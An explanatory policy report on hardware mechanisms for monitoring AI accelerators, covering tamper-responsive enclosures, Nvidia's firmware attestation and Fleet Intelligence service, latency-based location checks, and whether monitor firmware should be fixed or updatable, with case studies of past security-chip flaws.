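The usual detector is a mesh, a thin conductor that winds back and forth through the enclosure's walls. A circuit inside repeatedly measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance, which changes if somebody cuts or drills through the wall. The *flex HEGs memo* suggested a hard-wired version in 2024.

Another method detects intruding objects by sending radio waves around the inside of the enclosure and measuring changes in how they reflect. Petrie and Aarne cite a prototype that had been tested only against metal probes. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, abnormal voltages and sudden temperature changes. If several sensors can each trigger the response on their own, an attacker can't defeat the system by disabling one of them.

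The sensors also need power when the server is unplugged, including during shipping, so the enclosure needs a battery. If the device does nothing when the battery runs out, an attacker can wait until then and tamper with it undetected. If it treats the loss of power as an attack, a chip that spends too long in a warehouse will disable itself.

A different approach derives a secret key from the enclosure's own physical properties and needs no battery. Small variations in manufacturing give every mesh slightly different electrical properties. The device uses them as follows:

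1. When the device powers on, a circuit measures the mesh and computes a key from the result.
2. The device uses this key to decrypt information that it needs, such as its signing key.
3. The circuit then monitors the mesh, and erases the key and the decrypted information if the measurements change.

A device can use a physically unclonable function (PUF) to derive its decryption key from the physical properties of its enclosure. If somebody damages the enclosure while the power is off, the device derives the wrong key and can't decrypt anything.

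Computing the key can take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds, so the monitoring in the third step is still necessary. A PUF also protects reports better than it prevents use. To make a stolen accelerator useless, the device would have to encrypt something the accelerator can't run without, such as its firmware. But the same firmware may run on every chip of that model, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a single rogue employee at the manufacturer could unlock them all by leaking an unencrypted copy.

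### Erasing keys and disabling chips

The mildest response to tampering is to erase the device's keys. The chip can then no longer sign an attestation, so an attacker can't use it to send false reports. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator should also send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that the verifier can investigate any that stop sending it.

An accelerator without its signing key may still be able to train models. One solution is to erase a key that it needs to start up, as some commercial security modules already do. A more drastic solution is to damage the chip permanently. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this:

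- **Capacitors** could store energy during normal operation and release it as a damaging surge of voltage. This needs no change to the main chip, so it suits existing designs.
- **Antifuses** are tiny connections that start open and close permanently under high voltage. Designers could put thousands or millions of them in a chip that works only if they are in the right state, but they would have to include them from the start.
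- **Reactive coatings** could burn out parts of the chip. These are more experimental.

In *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), Mehmet Sencan tested a cruder method, using small commercial explosives on an older Nvidia data-centre GPU, the P100. Of eight tests with different arrangements, four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three had little or no clear effect. The explosives are cheap and have long been used in industry, but owners might need permits, trained staff and approval for transport. The tests covered only the destruction of the chip, not a complete system with tamper sensors. Few data centres would probably accept this method, since a false alarm could injure somebody.

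### Heat, repairs and false alarms

Much of the research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other low-power devices. But an Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and a rack of 72 gives off about 86 kilowatts, all of which has to cross the sealed boundary.

If the boundary runs between the chip and its cooler, it has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If the cooler is inside, air or liquid has to carry heat through the boundary. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path into the enclosure. With liquid cooling, a closed loop inside could transfer its heat to a second loop at the boundary. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that fast data connections have to cross the boundary too.

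Repairs are also difficult, because the safest enclosure is one that nobody ever opens. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. Even if all 466 were unexpected, that makes at most about 363 hardware faults, or

(363 ÷ 16,000) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 0.15 faults per accelerator per year.

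The number that require somebody to open a server is probably lower, since a restart can clear some faults.

False alarms could be expensive even if they are very rare. Suppose a sealed accelerator has one false alarm every 100 years on average. A fleet of 100,000 would have 1,000 a year. If each one destroyed a $30,000 chip, the owner would lose $30 million a year, or 1% of the fleet's purchase price. Petrie and Aarne guess that owners could tolerate a total cost increase of 1–2% in typical cases and 5% if regulations required it. Over four years, these false alarms would add 4%, which is most of the 5%.

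Erasing keys is a much less serious mistake if the manufacturer can give the chip new ones. But an attacker could then try to abuse the process for replacing keys.

### Sealing a chip, a tray or a rack

An enclosure could surround one chip, a server tray or a whole rack. In Nvidia's NVL72 design, each tray holds four of the rack's 72 GPUs. The fault rate from the Llama 3 run gives a rough upper limit on how often something inside each enclosure would fail:

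| Sealed unit | Accelerators inside | Hardware faults per year, at most | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 0.15 | Tampering needs very precise equipment | Needs close integration with the chip's design |
| Tray | 4 | 0.6 | Can fit standard server dimensions | One breach exposes four accelerators |
| Rack | 72 | 11 | Needs the least integration with each chip | Frequent faults, and one breach exposes 72 accelerators |

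Larger enclosures are probably quicker to develop because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip, but they have more surface to protect. Owners could include spare accelerators so that a sealed rack keeps working after a few failures. Petrie and Aarne think this would be easier in an NVL72, where the GPUs connect through central switches, than in Google's grid layout, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

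A smaller enclosure leaves more cables outside, so the chips have to encrypt more of their traffic. Rack-wide encryption like Vera Rubin's makes sealing individual trays or chips more practical.

Sealing each tray looks like the best compromise for a retrofit. But if the fault rate were close to the upper limit, someone whom both the owner and the verifier trust would have to open, repair and reseal each tray every year or two.

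The enclosures can also be layered. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for shielded racks around systems that hold the most sensitive models, and for accelerators that protect those models even if someone physically attacks the hardware.

### How strong the best enclosures are

In April 2025, four devices had the highest rating, Level 4, under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. IBM and Private Machines sell them. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, but the makers disclose little about how the protections work. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, though they can't estimate the cost per device. The technology would also have to change to fit AI accelerators and cope with their heat.

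Enclosures made for AI hardware are at an early stage. In its *Application Announcement*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered money for flexHEG prototypes. According to a job advert by jonathan h, the company TamperSec is developing an enclosure that it says prevents even nanometre-scale changes to AI chips. PL Network lists another team that has demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware at the AI Security Forum. Neither the advert nor the listing gives test results. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues wrote that existing protections still needed extensive testing on the high-performance chips used for AI.

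Ansari argues against aiming for perfect protection. For companies and non-state groups, bypassing the monitor only has to cost more than complying. States can defeat the protection on an individual chip, but Ansari considers it economically implausible for them to alter or probe thousands one by one. A backdoor inserted during design or manufacture is a greater danger because it could affect an entire production run. Ansari therefore recommends tamper evidence, modeled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a country has broken its nuclear commitments.

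This is a sensible standard for a treaty that gives inspectors access. It is less convincing for enforcement, because the argument about scale depends on the cost per chip, which is unknown. If a state developed a method that cost $10,000 a chip, it could unlock 100,000 accelerators for $1 billion, a third of their purchase price. O'Gara and colleagues also mention 2023 reports of assembly lines that converted gaming graphics cards for AI data centres. That work is much less delicate than editing a circuit, but it shows that people will modify GPUs on an industrial scale when it is profitable.

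### Repairing firmware inside a sealed enclosure

A strong enclosure makes the update channel more important, because an engineer can't open a sealed device to replace faulty firmware without leaving evidence or triggering the tamper response. Any repair has to arrive as an update, and an update that stops the device from starting could make the hardware useless.

An enclosure also doesn't protect against flaws in the code inside it. In 2001, Cambridge researchers exploited a software flaw to extract keys from the IBM 4758, an older security module, without breaching its tamper-responsive enclosure. IBM fixed the flaw with a new software version. A similar flaw in a monitor's firmware could be worse than a weak seal, because an attacker could exploit it on every chip without touching the hardware.

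The tamper sensors may also need adjusting. Engineers have to decide how large a change in a measurement counts as an attack, and they may discover only after deployment that vibration, ageing or a new cooling system causes false alarms. An update could correct the threshold. But anyone able to change it could make the sensors ignore a real attack, or make them so sensitive that ordinary conditions trigger the chips' destruction.

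Petrie and colleagues avoid this danger by keeping tamper detection and response completely separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger them remotely. A malicious firmware update could still block the accelerators, but a later update might restore them. To destroy 100,000 chips through the tamper response, an attacker would have to physically reach each enclosure.

With this separation, updates to the guarantee processor can't correct a badly chosen threshold. As a compromise, updatable firmware could control when the device sends a warning, while a fixed circuit decides when to erase keys or disable the chip. The fixed threshold could then be set conservatively, with inspectors following up the warnings. This works for chips in a known data centre, but nobody would be there to respond to warnings from smuggled chips, so the fixed threshold would have to be right from the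 start.

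## Proving which firmware a chip is running

If a sealed accelerator can be repaired only through updates, an outside verifier has to be able to check that the chip installed them. The verifier may be in another country and can't rely on the owner's word. Nvidia already sells GPUs that can send a signed list of their firmware, starting with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The GPUs produce this list as part of confidential computing, the feature that extends a trusted execution environment from the CPU to the GPU.

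Nvidia has published only an outline of how this works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University worked out much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026). They recorded the traffic between an H100 and its driver, the software on the CPU that operates the GPU, and compared the recordings with Nvidia's patents, talks and forum posts.

### How a Hopper GPU starts

A Hopper GPU contains several small control processors that start one after another:

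1. Some boards have an external root of trust, a separate security controller from the chipmaker Microchip. It checks the firmware of the GPU's Foundation Security Processor.
2. The Foundation Security Processor's own boot ROM checks the same firmware again, and the processor starts.
3. The driver supplies firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the chip. The Foundation Security Processor checks the signature on a short opening piece of this firmware. That piece then loads and checks the main part.
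4. The GPU System Processor starts SEC2, a processor that Nvidia designed for confidential computing.

On boards with the Microchip controller, an attacker who gets past one check on the Foundation Security Processor's firmware still faces the other.

The GPU System Processor's firmware usually comes with the driver, so an operator can update it by installing a new driver. This is convenient, but it means the owner's server delivers the firmware. The owner can't alter the firmware without invalidating its signature, but can hold back a new version or supply an old one that Nvidia also signed. Rollback protection has to block the old versions.

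### The identity key and the attestation key

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique Device Identity Key into fuses in each GPU. Nobody can change the key afterwards, and according to Nvidia's patents, only SEC2 can read it.

The GPU signs its reports with a separate attestation key. It calculates this key from a secret in its fuses and the hashes of certain firmware:

attestation key = derive(fused secret, firmware measurements)

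If any of that firmware changes, the attestation key changes too. The Device Identity Key signs a certificate showing that the attestation key belongs to this particular GPU.

This arrangement helps the chip recover from some flaws. Suppose a bug in version 1 lets an attacker copy the attestation key. Version 2 gives the chip a different key, which the attacker can't calculate without the fused secret. But the stolen key can still produce valid signatures, including on a false report that lists version 2's hashes. The verifier therefore has to recognize that the key belongs to version 1, either because the key's certificate identifies the firmware or because the manufacturer has revoked the key. If the bug exposed the fused secret, an update wouldn't help, because the secret is permanent.

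### How the verifier checks a report

In Nvidia's usual arrangement, the verifier is a program inside the CPU's trusted execution environment. It works through these steps:

1. It collects five certificates. The GPU supplies one for the attestation key and one for the device's identity. The driver supplies the provisioner, model and root certificates, which link the GPU to Nvidia. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because an attacker who controlled the driver could supply a false one.
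2. It checks the signatures that connect the certificates, and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of them.
3. It requests the GPU's report and checks the signature against the attestation certificate.
4. It reads the driver and VBIOS versions in the report. (The VBIOS is firmware stored on the GPU board.) It downloads the reference measurements for those versions from Nvidia and checks the signatures on them too.
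5. It compares the report's 64 measurement records with the reference measurements. Each record contains the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting.

If any record doesn't match an allowed value, the GPU fails the check. Separate records are more useful to an investigator than a single running total, because they show which component didn't match.

### What an update changes

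Most of the evidence that identifies the chip stays the same after an update, while the evidence about its firmware changes:

| Part of the check | After a firmware update |
|---|---|
| Boot ROM and Device Identity Key | Unchanged, because they are permanent |
| Signature check at start-up | Same method, with a new signature for the new firmware |
| Attestation key and its certificate | New if the update changes firmware used to calculate the key |
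| The other four certificates | Unchanged |
| Revocation check | Same result unless Nvidia revokes a certificate |
| 64 measurement records | A new hash for each component that changed |
| Reference measurements | The verifier needs the set for the new version |

The check in the last row can fail even when the chip is working properly. If the manufacturer releases firmware before publishing the reference measurements for it, chips whose owners update promptly will fail. This is less likely with Nvidia's chips because Nvidia generates reference measurements as part of each VBIOS build.

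### A current, an outdated and an unknown version

Suppose a regulator monitors 100,000 accelerators with a system like Hopper's. Version 11 of the firmware has a flaw that lets owners falsify reports, and the manufacturer has just released version 12 to fix it. The regulator receives reports from three chips, all with valid certificates and signatures.

Chip A reports version 12. Its 64 records match the reference measurements for that version, so the regulator accepts the report.

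Chip B reports version 11, and its records also match, because it is running what the manufacturer released. It would pass on the comparison alone, so the regulator needs a separate rule about which approved versions are still acceptable. Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service, checks machines against the company's database of known vulnerabilities and lists their firmware versions in its inventory, according to the release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*.

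Because this flaw undermines the reports themselves, the regulator should stop relying on Chip B's reports immediately, though it could still give the owner 30 days to update before imposing a penalty. It should also reconsider older reports from every chip that ran version 11, including Chip A, because somebody may have discovered the flaw before the manufacturer did. If the flaw were minor, the regulator could keep accepting Chip B's reports during the 30 days.

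Chip C reports a version for which the regulator has no reference measurements. The version could be a new release, a test build that left the factory by mistake, or a sign that somebody has defeated secure boot. The report doesn't show which, so the regulator shouldn't trust the report or treat it as proof of cheating. The regulator should then ask the manufacturer whether it signed that version. If it didn't, an inspector should look at the chip.

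If 90,000 chips are like A, 9,990 like B and ten like C, inspectors know to visit the ten like C first. The owners of the 9,990 chips like B, which have outdated firmware, mostly just need to install the update.

Fleet Intelligence checks each GPU daily or on demand. Without rollback protection, an owner could restart a chip with an older signed firmware version after one check and restore the current version before the next. Unannounced checks would make the owner more likely to be caught.

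### What changed with Blackwell

On Blackwell, Hopper's successor, SEC2 can also start the GPU System Processor. Gu and colleagues found this in the driver's code and suggest that Nvidia is moving more of the early security work into SEC2. A verifier's checks may therefore need revising for each chip generation, even if the reports look similar.

Blackwell also encrypts traffic between GPUs. The first Hopper software could protect only one GPU at a time. Nvidia later added support for several, which required new VBIOS, driver and application software. But the update left traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, unencrypted to preserve performance.

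On both generations, data moving between the CPU and GPU passes through a shared area of memory, so software has to encrypt it first. Nvidia plans to let Blackwell GPUs access the CPU's protected memory directly. Linux received the first part of the necessary support in February 2026, with more due in later releases. Buyers of a new chip may therefore need updates to add security features as well as to fix flaws.

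### The performance cost

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same jobs on a server with eight B200 GPUs, with protection on and off. With well-configured software, protection made a large language model run about 1.5% slower on four GPUs and 3% slower on eight.

Standard software ran 30–40% slower with protection. Much of the slowdown came from the encrypted channel that carries the CPU's instructions. Sending one instruction took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without. A simulated step of text generation, with about 181 instructions, took 2.4 times as long with protection. Combining these instructions into one submission cut the slowdown to about 4%. Better software can therefore remove most of the slowdown without any change to the chip.

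Training on eight GPUs was 10–13% slower because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data. This slowdown is harder to avoid, and it matters more to a regulator that wants to monitor large training runs. It is well above the 3% of computing power calculated earlier for encrypting an H100's NVLink traffic. That calculation covered only the arithmetic, not the time GPUs lose waiting for data. The slowdown also exceeds the 5% cost increase that Petrie and Aarne guess owners would tolerate under regulation. If it were the same across 100,000 accelerators at $30,000 each, the lost capacity would be worth $300 million to $390 million.

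That extrapolation is uncertain, because Asad and Grunseid tested a single server. They didn't measure the overhead of attestation itself or of protecting traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to do efficiently. Signing 64 hashes once a day should take very little of the chip's time, though. The large overhead applies only to monitors that need the encryption, such as software that records a training run inside the trusted execution environment.

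Confidential computing also makes some kinds of monitoring harder. Nvidia's profiling tools normally show in detail what a GPU is doing, but in this mode they stop tracing its work so that they can't leak protected data. A monitor could not rely on those tools to track the workload and would need access from inside the protected environment or from the GPU's own firmware.

### How much depends on Nvidia

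Nvidia provides the identity keys, signs the firmware, publishes the reference measurements and runs the revocation service. If Nvidia signed firmware that sent false reports, and Nvidia also published matching measurements, that firmware would pass every check. So would malicious firmware from someone who had stolen the relevant signing keys.

A verifier could keep its own list of firmware versions that its experts have examined and reject all others, including new updates on Nvidia's list, until the experts have reviewed them. But the experts would need the source code, or at least enough documentation to understand what the firmware does.

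Much of that information is secret. Gu and colleagues couldn't establish which processor produces the attestation. It is the Foundation Security Processor according to an Nvidia talk, but SEC2 according to the patents. Gu and colleagues argue that which one it is makes no difference to security, because both are inside the trusted boundary. That is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts Nvidia, but a government that wants to inspect the hardware for a backdoor needs to know which processor to inspect.

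The team also scanned the H100's control registers, small storage locations that hold settings and status information. With confidential computing on, 1,042 of about 4.2 million locations still returned a value to the server. They may all be harmless, but Nvidia hasn't explained what they do, and Gu and colleagues want it to.

Attestation also provides little evidence of the approved code's quality. Gu and colleagues studied six routes that carry data between the CPU and GPU, and found that several exposed information about the GPU's activity, such as status signals or the timing of transfers. They couldn't assess the route used by CUDA, Nvidia's main programming platform, because its software is closed-source. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

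Some weaknesses are easier to repair than others. Older drivers used the same key for ordinary commands and for commands to erase memory, and newer ones use separate keys. But SEC2 can't encrypt the signals it sends back to the driver, and Gu and colleagues don't know why. If the limit is in SEC2's circuits, new firmware can't remove it.

The measurements also describe only the code the chip loaded. If an attacker exploits a bug after start-up to change how the chip behaves, the recorded hashes can stay the same.

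### Physical attacks that patches may not fix

In 2025, researchers with physical access to fully updated servers undermined the attestation those servers produced. Intel's notice about some of this research, *TEE.fail* (2025), covers its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors and doesn't offer a patch. Intel says physical attacks of this type are out of scope, meaning that it doesn't promise its products will resist them.

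This position is understandable for ordinary cloud computing, where the provider has little reason to attack its own customers, but a compute monitor has to resist attacks by its owner. Nvidia's confidential computing has a similar gap, because its threat model excludes sophisticated attacks that open the chip's package.

Attacks on the CPU matter even if nobody touches the GPU. Intel's attestation service supports the H100 and B200, and its documentation describes the GPU's protected environment as an extension of the CPU's. Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises the CPU's protected environment also undermines the GPU's. The GPU's signature may still be valid, but the verifier can't be sure that the software around the GPU is reporting the workload accurately.

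A rule that every chip must run the latest firmware can't solve this. In the earlier example, Chip A could be as vulnerable to a physical attack as Chip B, and its report would still show no problem. Intel and AMD can issue new firmware to fix software flaws, and the verifier can then raise the minimum version it accepts. For attacks that the manufacturer hasn't committed to fixing, the verifier has to rely on seals, inspections or replacement hardware. A monitoring agreement should state which attacks the manufacturer must patch, so that inspectors know which ones they have to guard against by other means.

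### Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence is the largest working example of Nvidia's approach. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional service that customers would install themselves, and said then that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. The service became generally available in May 2026 and is free.

A program called an agent runs on each server and sends data such as temperature, power use and errors to Nvidia's cloud. The agent can't change the GPU's settings, and its code is public, so owners can check what it collects. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, it also collects signed firmware measurements. Nvidia compares these with its reference measurements and returns a pass or fail result.

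The service supports Hopper GPUs but not their attestation, even though the hardware can produce it. So for an H100, Nvidia relies on reports from software on the owner's server. Nvidia hasn't said how many of the more than 100,000 GPUs in its headline figure can prove their identity and firmware, which makes the figure hard to interpret. Even the full number is only about what one very large training run might use.

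An Nvidia official told reporters before the release that the software estimates location by measuring communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reported that the software is about as accurate as other internet-based location services. That is enough to indicate a country, but not a particular building.

An estimate of this kind is weaker than a maximum distance based on the speed of light because it relies on assumptions about how fast data normally travels through the network, so an owner could distort it by adding delay. The maximum distance remains valid however slow the network is, but it becomes less useful, since each extra millisecond in a round trip adds 150 kilometres. Suppose a GPU in southern Malaysia answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds. It must be within 600 kilometres of the server, which rules out mainland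 China. If congestion stretches the reply to 20 milliseconds, the limit grows to 3,000 kilometres, which is far enough to include Shenzhen, and an owner who has done nothing wrong can no longer prove that the GPU is outside mainland China.

Using more servers narrows down where the chip can be, because it must lie within the permitted distance of all of them. If the GPU signs the reply with its own key, the timing limits how far away that GPU can be. If only the agent replies, the timing limits how far away the server running the agent can be, and the verifier needs other evidence that the GPU is attached to that server.

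Operators can stop the agent or remove its credentials, after which it no longer sends data, according to Nvidia's *Usage* guide. They also set each machine's "compute zone", the label that groups machines by site, and Nvidia's *Inventory* guide states that the service takes this label from the agent. Operators can request an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature, but the signature would show only that Nvidia issued the report, not that the site label is correct.

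These controls suited an optional maintenance tool, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, so that the Commerce Department can audit which chips they have and where. CBS News reported that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia hasn't disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalties will be, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the company hasn't given a start date or said exactly how audits will verify location.

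Requiring providers to enrol all their GPUs makes a missing report more informative. When the service was optional, a GPU that sent no report might have belonged to somebody who didn't want the service. Under the requirement, a missing report needs an explanation, and Nvidia or the government can send somebody to inspect the GPU. The site visits are therefore important, particularly for Hopper GPUs.

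The requirement is less useful further down the supply chain. On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. He cited Fleet Intelligence as part of the company's response, but said the diversion probably involved "our customer's customer's customer", according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. Those buyers may never have enrolled their chips. TecnoAndroid points out that knowing a chip's location isn't enough to identify who is using it, since a company can rent computing power in another country without importing hardware.

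## Deciding what stays fixed and what can be updated

Attestation can't expose malicious firmware that the manufacturer has approved. How much harm such firmware could do depends on how much of the monitor an update can change. Designers can decide separately whether to allow updates to the boot ROM, the code and keys used to check signatures, the logic that interprets the accelerator's work, and the rules that this logic applies. Petrie and Aarne's design would allow some kinds of update to require approval from different parties or to take effect only under certain conditions.

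### Four layers

The boot ROM is the part that most needs to be permanent, because anyone who could rewrite it could make the chip accept any firmware, and no later check would be reliable. Mistakes in it are permanent too, so engineers try to put as little there as possible. OpenTitan's boot ROM mainly checks the signature on a second stage, the ROM extension, which sits in rewritable memory and handles start-up tasks that would otherwise have to be in the ROM. Some other chips set aside a little one-time programmable memory for corrections to the ROM. This lets a manufacturer fix mistakes found before shipping, but an attacker who could write to this memory could use it to change what the ROM does, so the manufacturer should lock it before selling the chip.

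The next layer checks whether an update is genuine. It should always require a valid signature, but the keys sometimes have to change because somebody may steal one. A chip can store the fingerprints of several public keys and retire a compromised one by blowing a fuse, as Caliptra does. A chip with four keys could survive the theft of three, if they were stolen one at a time. But blowing a fuse is irreversible, and a thief with one key might try to retire the others first. The permanent code therefore shouldn't let anyone retire the other keys using only one key.

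In Petrie and Aarne's design, an update could change the rules for accepting later updates. This would be useful if, for example, a new country joined a treaty and wanted a say over the firmware. But it would also let a single malicious update block every attempt to remove it.

It is harder to decide whether the monitoring logic should be updatable. It can read the accelerator's data, so a malicious version could do the owner serious harm. But it is also the largest body of code and the quickest to go out of date. Nvidia's H100 introduced an 8-bit floating-point format, a compact way of storing numbers, and Blackwell added a 4-bit one, so a monitor that recognised only older formats would undercount the work. Reinforcement learning also now takes up much more of the computation behind leading models, and much of that computation is text generation, which looks like ordinary use of a finished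 model. Code written in 2022 to recognise training could easily misclassify reinforcement learning.

Petrie and Aarne suggest running some or all of the monitoring logic on FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. Experts can inspect the published arrangement, and an FPGA's uniform structure may make hidden additions easier to find. An update could also repair what would be a hardware flaw in an ordinary chip, but a malicious update could change more than it could on an ordinary chip.

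They also suggest running the same instructions on guarantee processors from different manufacturers and comparing the results. With three processors, two could outvote one that contained a backdoor. This wouldn't protect against a malicious update, because all three would run the same code.

A better protection against bad updates is a permanent circuit that limits what the monitor can send out. Suppose the limit is 10,000 bytes a day per chip, which is enough for a signed report with 64 hashes. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. If malicious firmware on 100,000 chips sent out a different part of the model from each one, the theft would take

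(2 × 10¹² bytes) ÷ (100,000 × 10,000 bytes per day) = 2,000 days,

or about five and a half years. The limit wouldn't protect a short secret such as an encryption key, which fits easily into one day's report.

Rules and parameters need to change most often. When CNAS proposed its on-chip mechanisms in January 2024, one possible use was to support an executive order that President Biden had signed the previous October. The order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. If those thresholds had been fixed in a chip's silicon, they would have been obsolete before the chip reached most customers.

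Permanent code could still restrict the threshold to a range, such as 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ operations, so that nobody could switch off reporting by setting the threshold far too high. But according to Epoch AI, the computing power used in the largest training runs grew four to five times a year up to 2024. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about 18 months, so a range that looks generous when the chip is designed could be useless by the time the chip is common. It makes more sense to put such limits in updatable code that is harder to change than the threshold itself.

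### The arguments for fixed firmware and for updates

Making all the firmware unchangeable has three advantages: nobody can subvert it later, experts need to inspect it only once, and the monitor can't gain new powers.

Even if firmware can't be updated, an attacker who finds a serious enough flaw may be able to run their own code on the device. This would work like an update, and the manufacturer couldn't issue one of its own to reverse it.

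Inspecting fixed firmware only once saves work, especially for a country that would otherwise have to review a new version every few months. But the inspection depends on the inspectors' skill, and they also need a way to confirm that the chips they receive match the design they examined. If they miss a flaw, a second inspection could reveal it, but they couldn't fix it with an update.

The worry about new powers is the most convincing of the three. CNAS points out that governments needn't use the mechanisms as soon as they are in the chips, and presents this as an advantage because it allows a rapid response to new threats. A foreign buyer could see it as a risk, because the current US government might promise to use the monitor only to check location but can't bind the next one.

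Designers can address much of this worry without giving up updates. If the hardware contains no connection through which the monitor can stop the accelerator, no update can add one. If the monitor can't read the accelerator's memory, an update can't make it start copying models. Inspectors could check these limits once, in the circuits, while the manufacturer kept repairing the code that works within them. The buyer would give up some protection against flaws but would be certain of what the monitor can never do.

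There are also three reasons to allow updates: the code will have flaws, AI workloads will change, and so will the rules. These reasons are strong for a monitor that classifies training runs, but weaker for one that only answers a landmark server. Rules can also change without an update if someone outside the chip applies them, as with Petrie's security blocks.

A very small program could be free of flaws, particularly if engineers can prove mathematically that the code does what they intended. But companies that make security chips specialise in small, carefully reviewed code and have still made serious mistakes.

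### Four flaws in security hardware

In October 2017, researchers led by a team at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic announced a flaw in security chips that the German company Infineon made for laptops, identity cards and security keys. A software library on the chips generated RSA keys, a common type of key for signatures and encryption, with a hidden pattern that let attackers work out some private keys from the public ones. Chips with the flaw had been on sale since at least 2012.

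An update could help only some of the products. For laptops, Infineon supplied new firmware, which computer makers passed on to their customers. Owners also had to replace the keys that the old firmware had generated. The researchers had told Infineon about the flaw in February, and the earliest public fixes came about eight months later.

Estonia had about 760,000 affected identity cards, which people used for banking, signing contracts and voting. The government suspended the cards' certificates on 3 November 2017 and gave holders until the end of March 2018 to update them. The update replaced the cards' RSA keys with elliptic-curve keys, which the chips already supported. If the chips had supported only RSA, Estonia would have needed new cards, which would have cost €19 million at an assumed €25 each, not including the staff to hand them out.

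Yubico, which makes small security keys for logging in to computers and websites, had used the same library in its YubiKey 4. Nobody can update a YubiKey's firmware, so the company offered affected customers free replacements.

The company had the same problem again in September 2024, when Thomas Roche of the French security firm NinjaLab showed that another Infineon library leaked information about elliptic-curve private keys to an attacker with physical access and laboratory equipment. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level security certifications. This is evidence against inspecting fixed firmware once and relying on it permanently.

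Yubico had been selling keys with its own library instead of Infineon's since May 2024, but its advisory confirmed that older keys would stay vulnerable. The only complete fix was to replace them, at about $50 each. Replacing two keys for each of 10,000 staff would have cost an organisation about $1 million. Yubico rated the flaw as moderate because an attacker first has to get hold of somebody's key.

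Yubico makes its firmware permanent so that attackers can't replace it. This is reasonable for a $50 device that its owner wants to protect, but harder to justify for a monitor on a $30,000 accelerator, where the likely attacker is the owner, who already has the hardware.

In September 2019, a researcher published a flaw in Apple's boot ROM that affected every iPhone from the 4S (2011) to the X (2017). The flaw was in code that handles USB connections, and the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University confirmed that no update could remove it. Apple's newer chips, on sale since 2018, didn't have the flaw, but the cheapest iPhone with one cost $599. The damage was limited because an attacker needed a cable connection and had to repeat the attack after every restart, but neither condition would hinder the owner of a data centre. The case also supports keeping communications code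 out of a boot ROM wherever possible.

AMD's flaw was in the signature check itself. AMD's processors are supposed to accept microcode, the low-level code that controls how they carry out instructions, only if AMD has signed it. Google researchers found that the check relied on an unsuitable hash function, so somebody with administrator access to a server could install microcode that AMD had never signed. According to AMD's security bulletin, this could defeat the processors' trusted execution environment.

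An update fixed the flaw even though the faulty code was in the processor's ROM. AMD used a separate security processor, which starts before the main cores, to install a corrected check before those cores could load any microcode. Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024. AMD sent its customers a fix 83 days later, on 17 December, and the companies announced the flaw on 3 February 2025, 131 days after Google's report. Data centres then had to install the update and restart their servers, but didn't have to replace any processors.

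So a flaw in permanent code can sometimes be fixed, if another component starts earlier and can override that code. That component then has to be trustworthy. If the security processor's own boot ROM had contained the same kind of mistake, AMD might have had no way to correct it.

These cases help show how long repairs take. Updates took from about three months to more than a year to reach users, and devices without updates stayed vulnerable until somebody replaced them. The cases don't show how often a given design will fail, because they are well-known failures among a huge number of products.

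### Comparing the exposure

A simple calculation can combine these considerations. A chip's expected exposure is the rate at which people discover serious flaws multiplied by the time each one takes to repair. Updatable firmware has an additional term for abusive updates, which are malicious versions that the chip accepts as genuine:

fixed exposure = *F* × *R*

updatable exposure = *U* × *r* + *A* × *t*

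*F* and *U* are the numbers of flaws per year in fixed and updatable firmware, and *R* and *r* are the corresponding repair times in years. *A* is the number of abusive updates per year, and *t* is the time to undo one.

The following inputs are assumptions, not measurements:

- Fixed firmware has 0.05 serious flaws a year, or one every 20 years. Updatable firmware has 0.2, or one every five years, because it is larger and changes more often.
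- Repairing fixed firmware means replacing the hardware, which takes 3.7 years. This is the low end of Petrie and Aarne's estimate for built-in monitors.
- Repairing updatable firmware takes 0.33 years, or four months, about as long as AMD's flaw took to become public.
- An abusive update also takes 3.7 years to undo, because the malicious version blocks later updates and somebody has to replace the chip.

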